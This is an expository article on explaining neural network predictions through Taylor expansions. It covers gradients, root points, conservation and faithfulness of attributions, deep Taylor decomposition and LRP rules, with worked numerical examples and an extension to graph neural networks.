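# Explaining deep networks by Taylor expansion, and extending the method to graphs

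## Networks, graphs and Taylor's theorem

A deep neural network is a function that passes its input through many simple layers. Training sets the numbers inside those layers, often millions of them. The trained network can label images or predict the energy of a molecule, but it does not show which parts of the input its answer depended on. Researchers in explainable AI try to work this out afterwards, and one of their older tools is the Taylor expansion from calculus. It approximates a complicated function near a chosen reference point by adding a constant, one term for each input, and further terms for combinations of inputs. The single-input terms seem to show how much each pixel or word contributed to the output.

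How far that reading holds depends on the shape of the function between the reference point and the input being studied. For a graph neural network, whose input is a set of nodes and the links between them, it also depends on where the graph enters the network.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write a network with $d$ hidden layers as

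$$f = T^{(d+1)} \circ \sigma \circ T^{(d)} \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ T^{(1)}, \qquad T^{(\ell)}(x) = A^{(\ell)}x + b^{(\ell)},$$

where the input goes in at the right and the output comes out at the left. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and a neuron is active when its output is positive.

Without the ReLUs, the layers would reduce to one matrix and one constant. A network with ReLUs also simplifies as long as the same neurons stay active, and computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$ for some vector $w$ and constant $c$. The vector $w$ is the gradient of $f$. Each of its entries is a partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes with one input.

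A small network from the same paper illustrates this. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three neurons each and no biases, and it computes $\max(-y, \min(0,-x))$. When $0<x<y$, the first two neurons in each hidden layer are active and the output is $-x$, so the gradient is $(-1, 0)$. When $x$ grows past $y$, one neuron in the second layer switches off, the output becomes $-y$, and the gradient jumps to $(0,-1)$. The output is still continuous there, because $-x$ and $-y$ are equal where $x=y$.

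Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, define the linear region around an input as all the points that share its gradient and can be reached from it without passing through a point with a different gradient. The little network has three such regions, with outputs $-x$, $-y$ and $0$, but seven patterns of active neurons, because different patterns can compute the same function. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, which give counts from three to seven for this example, and they trace small errors in earlier papers to confusion between definitions.

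Real networks have far more than three regions. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the maximum number typically grows exponentially with the number of layers and the number of inputs. The expected number, over reasonable random choices of the weights, is much smaller, at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. That bound is still very large for images, which often have a thousand inputs or more, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

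### Taylor's theorem in several variables

Let $a$ be the reference point and $h = x - a$ the displacement from it to the input $x$. In the form that Folland gives in his lecture notes *Higher-Order Derivatives and Taylor's Formula in Several Variables*, the expansion to second order is

$$f(a+h) = f(a) + \sum_{j} \partial_j f(a)\,h_j + \tfrac12 \sum_{j} \partial_j^2 f(a)\,h_j^2 + \sum_{j<k} \partial_j\partial_k f(a)\,h_j h_k + R.$$

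The zeroth-order term $f(a)$ is the output at the reference point. The first-order terms multiply each input's displacement by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The two remaining sums are second-order. Their coefficients come from the table of second derivatives, which Math Insight's *Introduction to Taylor's theorem for multivariable functions* calls the Hessian matrix. The remainder $R$ is everything the polynomial leaves out.

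The terms in $h_j h_k$ are hard to attribute to individual inputs. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ has zero first derivatives at $(0,0)$, so the first-order terms of its expansion there attribute nothing to either input. At the input $(2,3)$, the output is 6, all of it from the cross term, and the expansion does not determine how to divide it between $x_1$ and $x_2$. An effect that depends on inputs jointly and does not split into separate effects is called an interaction.

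If the expansion stops after the first-order terms, the error has a ceiling. Suppose no second derivative of $f$ exceeds $M$ in absolute value. Then Folland's general bound becomes

$$|R| \le \frac{M}{2}\,\big(|h_1| + |h_2| + \cdots + |h_n|\big)^2 .$$

Halving the distance to the reference point cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound requires $f$ to have continuous second derivatives throughout a convex open set that contains both points. A ReLU network meets this condition only if no boundary between regions crosses this set. At a boundary the gradient jumps, so the second derivative does not exist and there is no $M$ to put into the formula.

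Inside one linear region the situation could hardly be better. The network there is exactly $w\cdot x + c$, all second and higher derivatives are zero, and the first-order expansion has no error at all. In the example network, take the reference point $(1,2)$ and the input $(1.5,3)$. The output at the reference is $-1$ and the gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the expansion gives $-1 - 0.5 = -1.5$, which is the true output. (The region does not even need to be convex for this, since the same formula holds all over it.)

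If the reference point stays the same and the input moves to $(10,2)$, the expansion gives $-1-9=-10$. The true output is $-2$, because the path between the two points crosses the line $x=y$, beyond which $x$ has no influence. At $(100,2)$ the estimate is $-100$ and the true output is still $-2$. The shares are also wrong, because the expansion attributes the whole change to $x$, although most of the increase in $x$ had no effect.

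Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the error "cannot be bounded" once the reference point lies outside the input's linear region, because the gradient there might differ substantially. Strictly speaking, a ReLU network has only finitely many gradients, so the steepest one does bound the error at any fixed distance. But this bound grows with distance and depends on gradients that the expansion doesn't use, so the size of the error can't be determined from the reference point alone.

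So a safe reference point has to be in the same region as the input, and Sixt and Landgraf stress that these regions can be tiny. This leaves little choice of reference point, and the early methods depended on that choice.

### Attribution, conservation and faithfulness

An attribution, or relevance score, is a number given to one input, stating how much of the network's output is credited to it. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a picture, one score per pixel, and call it a heatmap. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, consider a function $f$ that is never negative and that measures how strongly an object is present in an image, with zero for absence. They write the score of pixel $p$ as $R_p(x)$. The first-order Taylor terms at a reference point $\tilde x$ supply one candidate:

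$$R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{x=\tilde x}\cdot (x_p - \tilde x_p).$$

They expand at a root point, a reference point where $f(\tilde x)=0$, so that the constant term disappears and the whole output is left to divide among the pixels. They also drop the higher-order terms because most of these involve several pixels at once and are harder to divide.

A set of scores has the conservation property if the scores add up to the output that they explain:

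$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The Taylor scores pass this test when the root point shares a linear region with the input. In general, their sum is off by the total of the dropped terms. If the reference point $\tilde x$ is not a root, the scores should naturally sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ instead, a property many papers call completeness.

Conservation sounds like a guarantee of quality, much as a balanced set of accounts does. Montavon and colleagues show with two deliberately silly heatmaps how weak it is. With $d$ pixels in the image, the first heatmap spreads the output evenly, and the second hands everything to a single pixel:

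$$R_p(x) = \frac{f(x)}{d} \ \text{ for every } p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_1(x) = f(x) \ \text{ and } R_p(x) = 0 \ \text{ for all other } p.$$

The scores in both heatmaps add up to $f(x)$ for every image and every network. None of the scores are negative, so both heatmaps also meet the paper's stricter requirement of being conservative and positive. Neither requires any knowledge of the network beyond its final output. There are infinitely many other conservative heatmaps, since one can choose all the scores but one at random and set the last so that the total is $f(x)$. The authors accept that no list of properties can define a meaningful heatmap in practice. They think the meaning has to come from the algorithm that produces the scores, with conservation as a constraint on that algorithm.

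Some later writers doubt that completeness should be a constraint at all. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops it from its axioms as overly restrictive, and derives a contradiction from requiring it without a baseline, a fixed input to compare against. Completeness is also a poor measure of quality because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, a method with completeness built in passes such a test trivially.

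The two silly heatmaps lack faithfulness, which is agreement between an attribution and how the network's output changes when someone changes or removes inputs. The same taxonomy lists several inequivalent ways to measure it. One is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see how far the prediction falls. Another is to keep only those inputs and see how much of the prediction survives.

A more demanding version uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Pick many random sets $S$ of $n$ inputs, replace the inputs in each set with baseline values to get a modified input $x^{\setminus S}$, and compute

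$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Big( f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S} R_j \Big).$$

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls this formula faithfulness correlation and credits it to Bhatt and colleagues. A high value means that removing the sets with large total scores lowers the output most. The correlation is undefined for the even heatmap, because every set of $n$ pixels has the same total score and a correlation requires both quantities to vary. It is defined for the one-pixel heatmap, but will be near zero if that pixel is part of the background and the network ignores it.

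The sensitivity-$n$ criterion requires the scores of any set of $n$ pixels to sum to exactly the change in output when that set is removed, whereas faithfulness correlation requires only that the two be proportional. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) observes that when $n$ is the total number of pixels, this reduces to completeness, or conservation. Conservation therefore tests only the removal of all pixels at once, which cannot show which pixels mattered. With $n=1$, the silly heatmaps fail on almost any real network. The even heatmap would pass only if the output fell by the same amount whichever pixel was removed, and the one-pixel heatmap only if removing a single corner pixel reduced the output to zero.

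None of these measurements is conclusive, since each depends on the baseline and on which sets one removes. Sixt and Landgraf add that evaluating explanations is circular, because people want explanations when they do not understand the network, and so they have no independent account to check an explanation against. Removal tests partly avoid this problem by querying the network itself.

### Graph neural networks

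Many inputs are better described by their connections than by a grid of pixels: atoms and bonds, say, or the words of a sentence and its grammatical structure. A graph neural network (GNN) gives every node of such a graph a list of numbers, its features, and repeatedly updates each node's features from those of its neighbours. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, split each update into two steps. The first, aggregate, collects what the neighbours have:

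$$Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1}.$$

Here $H_{t-1}$ is a table with one row of features per node, as it stands after layer $t-1$. $\Lambda$ is the adjacency matrix, the table of link weights, with a zero wherever two nodes have no link. It usually includes a link from each node to itself, so that a node keeps its own features in the mix. The second step, combine, turns each node's collected row into new features:

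$$H_{t,K} = \mathcal{C}_t(Z_{t,K}) \quad \text{for every node } K,$$

where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is typically a small neural network, the same one for every node. After $T$ such layers a readout function converts the final table into the output, for instance a class label for the whole graph. Because each layer moves information by one link, a node's final features can depend on nodes up to $T$ links away.

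The adjacency matrix $\Lambda$ appears in the aggregate step of every layer, while the node features appear only once, as the initial table $H_0$. Schnake and colleagues mention that modellers set $H_0$ to constant values when nothing is known about the individual nodes, which leaves the graph as the only informative input. In an ordinary image classifier, no input enters at every layer, since the pixels go in at the first layer and the weights stay the same from one image to the next.

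A graph of three nodes in a row, A, B and C, shows the effect on the algebra. Let their features be 1, 0 and 2, respectively. The link between A and B has weight $\lambda$, while the link between B and C and all the self-connections have weight 1. Suppose the combine step is just a ReLU, which changes nothing here because its inputs are all positive when $\lambda$ is positive.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
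| Initial features | $1$ | $0$ | $2$ |
| After layer 1 | $1$ | $\lambda + 2$ | $2$ |
| After layer 2 | $\lambda^2 + 2\lambda + 1$ | $2\lambda + 4$ | $\lambda + 4$ |

If the readout sums the bottom row, the output is $\lambda^2 + 5\lambda + 9$. Doubling all three initial features doubles the output, as expected of a ReLU network without biases. But the output is not linear in the link weight, since it goes from 9 to 15 to 23 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2. The squared term comes from A's feature, which passes to B in the first layer and back to A in the second, and is multiplied by $\lambda$ each time. More layers produce higher powers and products of different links' weights. These higher-order terms are why a first-order expansion in the graph leaves part of the output unexplained.

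## One first-order expansion of the whole network, 2010–2015

Economists were dividing differences among inputs decades before anyone drew a heatmap. The Oaxaca decomposition, from 1973, explains the gap in average log earnings between two groups of workers, M and F. An economist fits a separate linear regression to each group and then splits the gap in two:

$$\bar y^M - \bar y^F = \sum_j \beta^M_j\,(\bar x^M_j - \bar x^F_j) \;+\; \sum_j \bar x^F_j\,(\beta^M_j - \beta^F_j).$$

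The first sum is the part of the gap that the groups' different characteristics explain. If group M has two more years of schooling on average, and each year adds 0.05 to log earnings in M's regression, schooling contributes 0.1 to the gap. The second sum is the gap that would remain if the groups had the same characteristics, and economists examine it for evidence of discrimination.

A regression coefficient is a derivative, so each term in the first sum multiplies a derivative by a distance from a reference point, the average member of group F. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, derived the whole method as a first-order Taylor expansion and extended it to nonlinear models. They found that the decomposition of a nonlinear model always leaves a remainder unless one chooses an ad hoc basis for it. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear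 Models*, later removed the remainder by averaging each derivative along the straight line between the two group means. They also point out an old weakness of the original method, which is that exchanging the reference group changes the size of both parts, and in general neither answer is the right one. Montavon and colleagues credit Bazen and Joutard's decomposition as a theoretical foundation for relevance scores. Those scores also can leave a remainder and depend on the choice of reference.

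### Gradients as explanations

Machine-learning researchers started with the derivative alone. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines the explanation of a prediction at $x_0$ as the gradient of the class probability there, $\nabla p(x_0)$. A positive entry means that a small increase in the corresponding feature would make the class more probable.

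Their main test used a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model, not a neural network) that predicts from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were toxic and that five others counteracted toxicity. Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth toxic one, which very few compounds contain, came 81st. The gradients also reproduced the known exception that epoxides, which make most molecules more mutagenic, have no such effect in steroids. For almost all the steroids with an epoxide, the epoxide gradient was just below zero.

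This is good evidence that gradients can recover what a model has learnt, but they fail where the class probability peaks. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a horizontal row, the middle one belonging to a different class. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though the class depends only on the horizontal coordinate. The second-order Taylor term helps because the Hessian's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue lies along the horizontal axis, though it doesn't distinguish left from right. Where the probability is completely flat, derivatives of every order are zero and therefore useless.

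For image networks, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified the gradient by a Taylor expansion. If a class score were linear in the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A network's score $S$ is far from linear, so they approximate it near the given image $I_0$:

$$S(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}.$$

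The saliency map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the channels if the image is in colour. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues entered the maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. They took the top 5% of pixels by saliency as a sample of the object and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background. Because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they then used a colour-segmentation algorithm to label the remaining pixels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which trained on location labels, and 50.0% for their own fully supervised entry from the year before. The result supports the claim that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but leaves open whether the gradients' sizes measure anything.

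Montavon and colleagues later described this method as multiplying the gradient by the image, but the published map shows only the gradient's magnitude. The difference matters because a derivative alone does not give a share of the output. The first-order terms of an expansion at $I_0$ multiply $w$ by $I - I_0$, which is zero at the image $I_0$ itself, so computing shares requires a second point to measure from.

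Sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by its squared derivative, amounts to putting the second point a tiny step away. Montavon and colleagues take the reference $\xi = x - \delta\,\nabla f(x)$, a small step $\delta$ in the direction in which $f$ falls fastest. With a locally constant gradient, the expansion is

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_p \delta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right)^2 .$$

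The scores are never negative, but almost all of the output stays in the constant $f(\xi)$, which the expansion does not distribute among the inputs, so only the ratios between scores are informative.

### Expanding at a root or at the input

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) expands the classifier $f$ at a root $\tilde x$, where $f(\tilde x) = 0$. The classifier's output is positive when it detects an object and negative when it does not, so its roots form the decision boundary. The expansion gives the scores $R_p = \partial_p f(\tilde x)\,(x_p - \tilde x_p)$.

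The expansion uses the gradient at a root of $f$, a point on the decision boundary, instead of the gradient at the input $x$. The gradient at $x$ has no direct relationship to $f(x)$, the value to be explained. It also need not point towards the boundary, since following it may lead to a local optimum where the prediction has the same sign as before. The root should be close to $x$ to keep the remainder small, and if several roots are equally close, one can average over them.

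Bach and colleagues suggest finding a root by using other data points that the classifier puts on the opposite side. A continuous $f$ must cross zero on the line between $x$ and each of these points, and repeatedly halving the interval locates the crossing. They tried a Taylor expansion on a classifier that told polygons from circles. They expanded only the last stage, a function of image summaries with 128 entries, and used other rules to carry the scores from there to the pixels. Pixels near polygons received positive scores, pixels near circles weakly negative ones, and empty areas scores near zero.

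The alternative is to expand at the input after all and evaluate the expansion at the reference. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, use this form, which after a change of sign reads

$$f(x) - f(\tilde x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

The distances are the same as before, but the derivatives are now evaluated at the input. When the reference $\tilde x$ is zero, each score is the derivative at the input times the input itself, an attribution known as gradient × input. It requires no search for a root. According to Deng and colleagues, it was originally meant to sharpen saliency maps.

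### Two small examples

A single ReLU neuron, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, outputs 1 at the input $(1,1)$. Its gradient is $(1,1)$ wherever it is active. The nearest roots lie on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, where the neuron switches on. Because $f$ has no gradient on this line, the table uses the gradient from the active side.

| Gradient taken at | Distance measured from | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
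| $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the nearest root | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 1 |
| $(1,\,0)$, another root | $(1,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,\,0)$, a root in the flat part | $(0,\,0)$ | $(0,\,0)$ | 0 |
| $(1,\,1)$, the input | $(0,\,0)$ | $(1,\,1)$ | 2 |

The first two rows both conserve the output but give $x_1$ completely different scores. The root $(2,-1)$ would also conserve it, with scores of $-1$ and $2$. At $(0,0)$ the neuron is off, so the gradient and the scores are zero. The last row is gradient × input, whose scores add up to more than the output by the size of the bias. In any linear region, where $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$, the gradient × input scores add up to $w\cdot x = f(x)-c$, and here $c=-1$.

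Biases are not the only cause of a wrong total. The product $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ has none, and at $(2,3)$ its value is 6. The gradient there is $(3,2)$, so gradient × input gives $(6,6)$, which is 12 in all. The gradient at zero gives nothing, as the previous section showed. The nearest root is $(0,3)$, with gradient $(3,0)$ and scores $(6,0)$, while the root $(2,0)$ gives $(0,6)$. Both of these conserve the output, and the nearest root credits $x_1$ with everything merely because 2 is smaller than 3. (Later methods differ mainly in how they divide such a product.)

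To see why gradient × input gives exactly double, multiply both inputs by a number $s$. The output becomes $f(2s,3s)=6s^2$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $12s$, or 12 at $s=1$. By the chain rule the same derivative is $2\,\partial_1 f + 3\,\partial_2 f$, which is the sum of the gradient × input scores. The argument works for any differentiable function that is positively homogeneous of degree $k$, meaning that $f(sx)=s^k f(x)$ for every $s>0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $s$ gives

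$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(sx) = k\,s^{k-1} f(x),$$

and setting $s=1$ gives Euler's identity:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x) = k\,f(x).$$

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1 in its inputs, so its gradient × input scores add up to the output wherever the gradient exists. The product $x_1x_2$ has degree 2, so its scores add up to twice the output. Dividing the scores by the degree $k$ corrects the total, but only if the whole function has a single degree. For $x_1x_2+x_1$ at $(2,3)$, the output is 8 but the scores add up to 14, with 12 from the product and 2 from the linear term.

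### Why a good root is hard to find

Montavon and colleagues illustrate what a root should be with a photograph of a building. The ideal reference is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky left alone, so that $x-\tilde x$ contains only the building. No formula yields such an image, so they use the nearest root as a stand-in:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\xi)=0,\ \ \xi\in\mathcal X,$$

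where $\mathcal X$ is the set of allowed images. This takes an iterative search that evaluates and differentiates the network at every step. The problem is generally non-convex as well, so the search can stop at a root that is far from the nearest one, or find none.

A successful search can be worse, because image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are too small to see but change the prediction. Bach and colleagues warn that a local search can end at an image perturbed in this way, and that the resulting scores are then uninformative. At the nearest root of a smooth function, the gradient points in the same direction as $x-\tilde x$, so each score is proportional to $(x_p-\tilde x_p)^2$ and the heatmap shows the perturbation.

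This can happen even when the expansion has no error. Suppose that $f(x)=w\cdot x$ for an image of 10,000 pixels, that every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, and that the output is 100. The nearest root changes each pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every pixel then gets a score of 0.01. The scores sum to exactly 100, so they conserve the output, but they form the same uniform heatmap that Montavon and colleagues used to show how little conservation guarantees.

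Searching for a root along a line towards an image of another class avoids invisible changes, but a mixture of two photographs is usually not a plausible photograph, because natural images are sparse among all possible pixel arrays. Bach and colleagues expect roots from such mixtures to give similarly poor scores.

Montavon and colleagues tested expansion at the nearest root on a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLU neurons. The network had to output 100 if a pair of handwritten digits included a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. They accepted as a root the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The relevance scores were mostly positive and mainly on the correct digit, but their sum left a large fraction of the output unaccounted for. Sensitivity analysis did worse, assigning considerable relevance to the border of the image, which contains no information.

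The relevance is lost because this network's output is a sum of ReLU neurons, which makes it a convex function. A tangent plane to a convex function never rises above it, so an expansion at a root can only match or underestimate the output. Neurons that switch off between the image and the root are missing from the gradient at the root. Gradient × input would err in the opposite direction here. The network's biases are zero or negative, so its output for an all-zero input is zero, and by the same convexity the scores must add up to at least the full output.

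### Noisy gradients in deep networks

Gradient × input needs no search, but it relies on the gradient at a single point, and in a deep network that gradient can change abruptly over short distances. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied this to help explain why some architectures are easier to train. It used untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and $2$. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, with almost no correlation between the gradients at neighbouring inputs.

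They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers to the output. For 24 layers this is about one in 17 million. "Typical" means that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs, as if independent coin flips decided which neurons were active. A path through the network contributes to both gradients only if all its neurons are active for both inputs, and the fraction of paths that meet this condition shrinks toward zero as the number of layers grows.

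Gradients shatter much less in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With batch normalisation (a rescaling of the neurons' values), the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. If the network also shrinks each layer's own contribution to a tenth, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 at 100 layers.

For attribution, shattering would mean that two nearly identical images can get unrelated heatmaps, and that the gradient at a root poorly approximates the gradient at the input even when the two points are close. The evidence for this is indirect, because Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training, expect shattering to decrease during training, and did not examine heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues had already replaced the single expansion in 2015 with one small expansion per neuron, for which a root is much easier to find.

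## Deep Taylor decomposition, one expansion per neuron, 2015–2017

A ReLU neuron is far simpler than a network. It is linear where it is active and zero where it is off, with a flat boundary between the two regions, so finding a root takes a line of algebra instead of a search. Montavon and colleagues built deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) on this fact. DTD expands the network's output in terms of the neurons just below it, then expands each neuron's relevance in terms of the layer below, and continues down to the pixels.

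Bach and colleagues had already introduced the backward pass earlier in 2015 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that pass the output back through the network, layer by layer, as relevance. Each neuron passes on as much relevance as it receives, so the total stays the same in every layer. But this constraint does not determine how much each lower neuron should get, and Montavon and colleagues considered the choice of rules up to then mainly heuristic. They wanted to derive the rules from Taylor's theorem.

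### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

They begin with a network that has one hidden layer and adds up its neurons:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_j a_j, \qquad b_j \le 0.$$

The step from the output to the hidden neurons has only one possible root. The activations must add up to zero at a root, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so all of them must be zero. Every derivative of the sum is 1, so the relevance of neuron $j$ is its activation, $R_j = a_j$.

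The next step divides $R_j$ among the inputs. Take one active neuron and drop the index $j$, so that $R = w\cdot x + b > 0$. Its roots form the hyperplane where $w\cdot\tilde x + b = 0$. To pick one of them, start at the input $x$ and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron reaches zero:

$$\tilde x = x - t\,v, \qquad w\cdot(x - t\,v) + b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{w\cdot x + b}{w\cdot v} = \frac{R}{w\cdot v}.$$

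The gradient on the active side is $w$. The first-order Taylor term of input $i$ is therefore

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) = w_i\,t\,v_i = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'}v_{i'}}\;R .$$

An input's share is its weight times its component of the search direction, divided by the sum of these products over all inputs. With several hidden neurons, each has its own root, and an input's score is the sum of what it receives from all of them.

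The shares add up to 1 for every direction $v$ that reaches the hyperplane, so conservation always holds. If none of the weights is zero, setting $v_i = s_i/w_i$ produces any chosen shares $s_i$ that add up to 1. The choice of $v$ therefore determines the DTD rule, and the only constraint on it so far is that the root should be an input that could occur.

### Three rules from three kinds of input

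Where the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues take the nearest root. It lies in the direction of the weights, $v = w$, which gives the $w^2$ rule:

$$R_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'}^2}\,R .$$

The input $x$ affects this rule only through $R$, so a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image that activates it. A pixel whose value is zero can still get a large share.

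The inputs to a higher layer are ReLU outputs, and the nearest root may have negative coordinates, which no ReLU can produce. So the search runs instead from $x$ towards the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, describe this as slowly removing the excitatory inputs until the neuron switches off. The direction has $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. Writing $w_i^+$ for $\max(0,w_i)$, this gives the $z^+$ rule:

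$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}w_{i'}^+}\,R .$$

Pixels have a darkest value $l_i \le 0$ and a brightest value $h_i \ge 0$. Here the search heads for the image within these bounds that activates the neuron least, with $l_i$ wherever the weight is positive and $h_i$ wherever it is negative. With $w_i^- = \min(0,w_i)$, the result is the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, where $\mathcal B$ stands for the box of allowed values:

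$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i - l_i w_i^+ - h_i w_i^-}{\sum_{i'} \big(x_{i'} w_{i'} - l_{i'} w_{i'}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'}^-\big)}\,R .$$

In all three rules, the products $w_iv_i$ are zero or positive, so no input gets a negative score. Montavon and colleagues prove that the heatmaps are conservative and positive for any one-layer network of this form, provided the inputs are of the kind the rule assumes.

Requiring biases to be zero or negative ensures that the neuron is off at the far end of the search segment, so the segment must cross the boundary between off and active. The original motivation for this restriction was that it makes the all-zero input a root of the whole network. Sixt and Landgraf object that with negative biases every neuron is off at that input, so the gradient is zero and an expansion there explains nothing. They are right about the all-zero input, but the single-layer rules use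 an expansion at the crossing, with the gradient taken from the active side.

### How the LRP rules fit the formula

Several LRP rules turn out to be further choices of $v$. The simplest takes the input itself as the direction, $v = x$, and so moves in a straight line towards zero:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}w_{i'}}\,R .$$

Montavon and colleagues call this the $z$ rule. If the bias is zero, the root is the all-zero input and the rule coincides with LRP-0, the basic LRP rule. With a nonzero bias, the two rules differ because LRP-0 adds $b$ to the denominator, treating the bias as one more input. For the neuron $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ from the previous section, at the input $(1,1)$, the $z$ rule gives scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$. LRP-0 gives $(1,1)$, the same scores as gradient × input, and assigns the remaining $-1$ to the bias.

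LRP-$\varepsilon$ adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator of LRP-0. Samek, Arras and colleagues show in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, for a neuron with activation $a$, this amounts to stopping the search early, at the reference point $\delta x$ with $\delta = \varepsilon/(a+\varepsilon)$. The neuron is still slightly active there, and this remaining activation stays in the constant term instead of being distributed to the inputs. Weakly active neurons therefore lose a larger share of their relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and no bias, a neuron with activation 1 loses a fifth of its relevance, and one with activation 0.05 loses five sixths.

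The $\gamma$ rule came later, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It increases the influence of positive weights without discarding the negative ones:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i\,(w_i + \gamma w_i^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'} + \gamma w_{i'}^+)}\,R .$$

For a neuron without a bias, the LRP-$\gamma$ rule is the general formula with $v_i = (1+\gamma)\,x_i$ for positive weights and $v_i = x_i$ for the others. It equals LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

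One neuron with weights $w = (2,-1)$ and no bias is enough to compare them. For the input $(1,1)$, its output is $2 - 1 = 1$.

| Rule | Direction $v$ | Reference point | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $(2,\,-1)$ | $(0.6,\,1.2)$ | $(0.8,\,0.2)$ | 1 |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$, pixels from $-0.5$ to $1.5$ | $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ | $(0.57,\,1.14)$ | $(0.86,\,0.14)$ | 1 |
| $z^+$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(0.5,\,1)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 |
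| $\gamma = 1$ | $(2,\,1)$ | $(0.33,\,0.67)$ | $(1.33,\,-0.33)$ | 1 |
| LRP-0 | $(1,\,1)$ | $(0,\,0)$ | $(2,\,-1)$ | 1 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $(1,\,1)$ | $(0.2,\,0.2)$ | $(1.6,\,-0.8)$ | 0.8 |

The second input has a negative weight, so it lowers the output. Yet its score is positive under the $w^2$ rule, zero under $z^+$ and negative under LRP-0, because each rule compares the input with a different reference value. The second input is 1.2 at the $w^2$ root, so its score is positive because its actual value of 1 lowers the output less. The $z^+$ root leaves it unchanged, so its score is zero. LRP-0 compares it with zero, and the change from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1.

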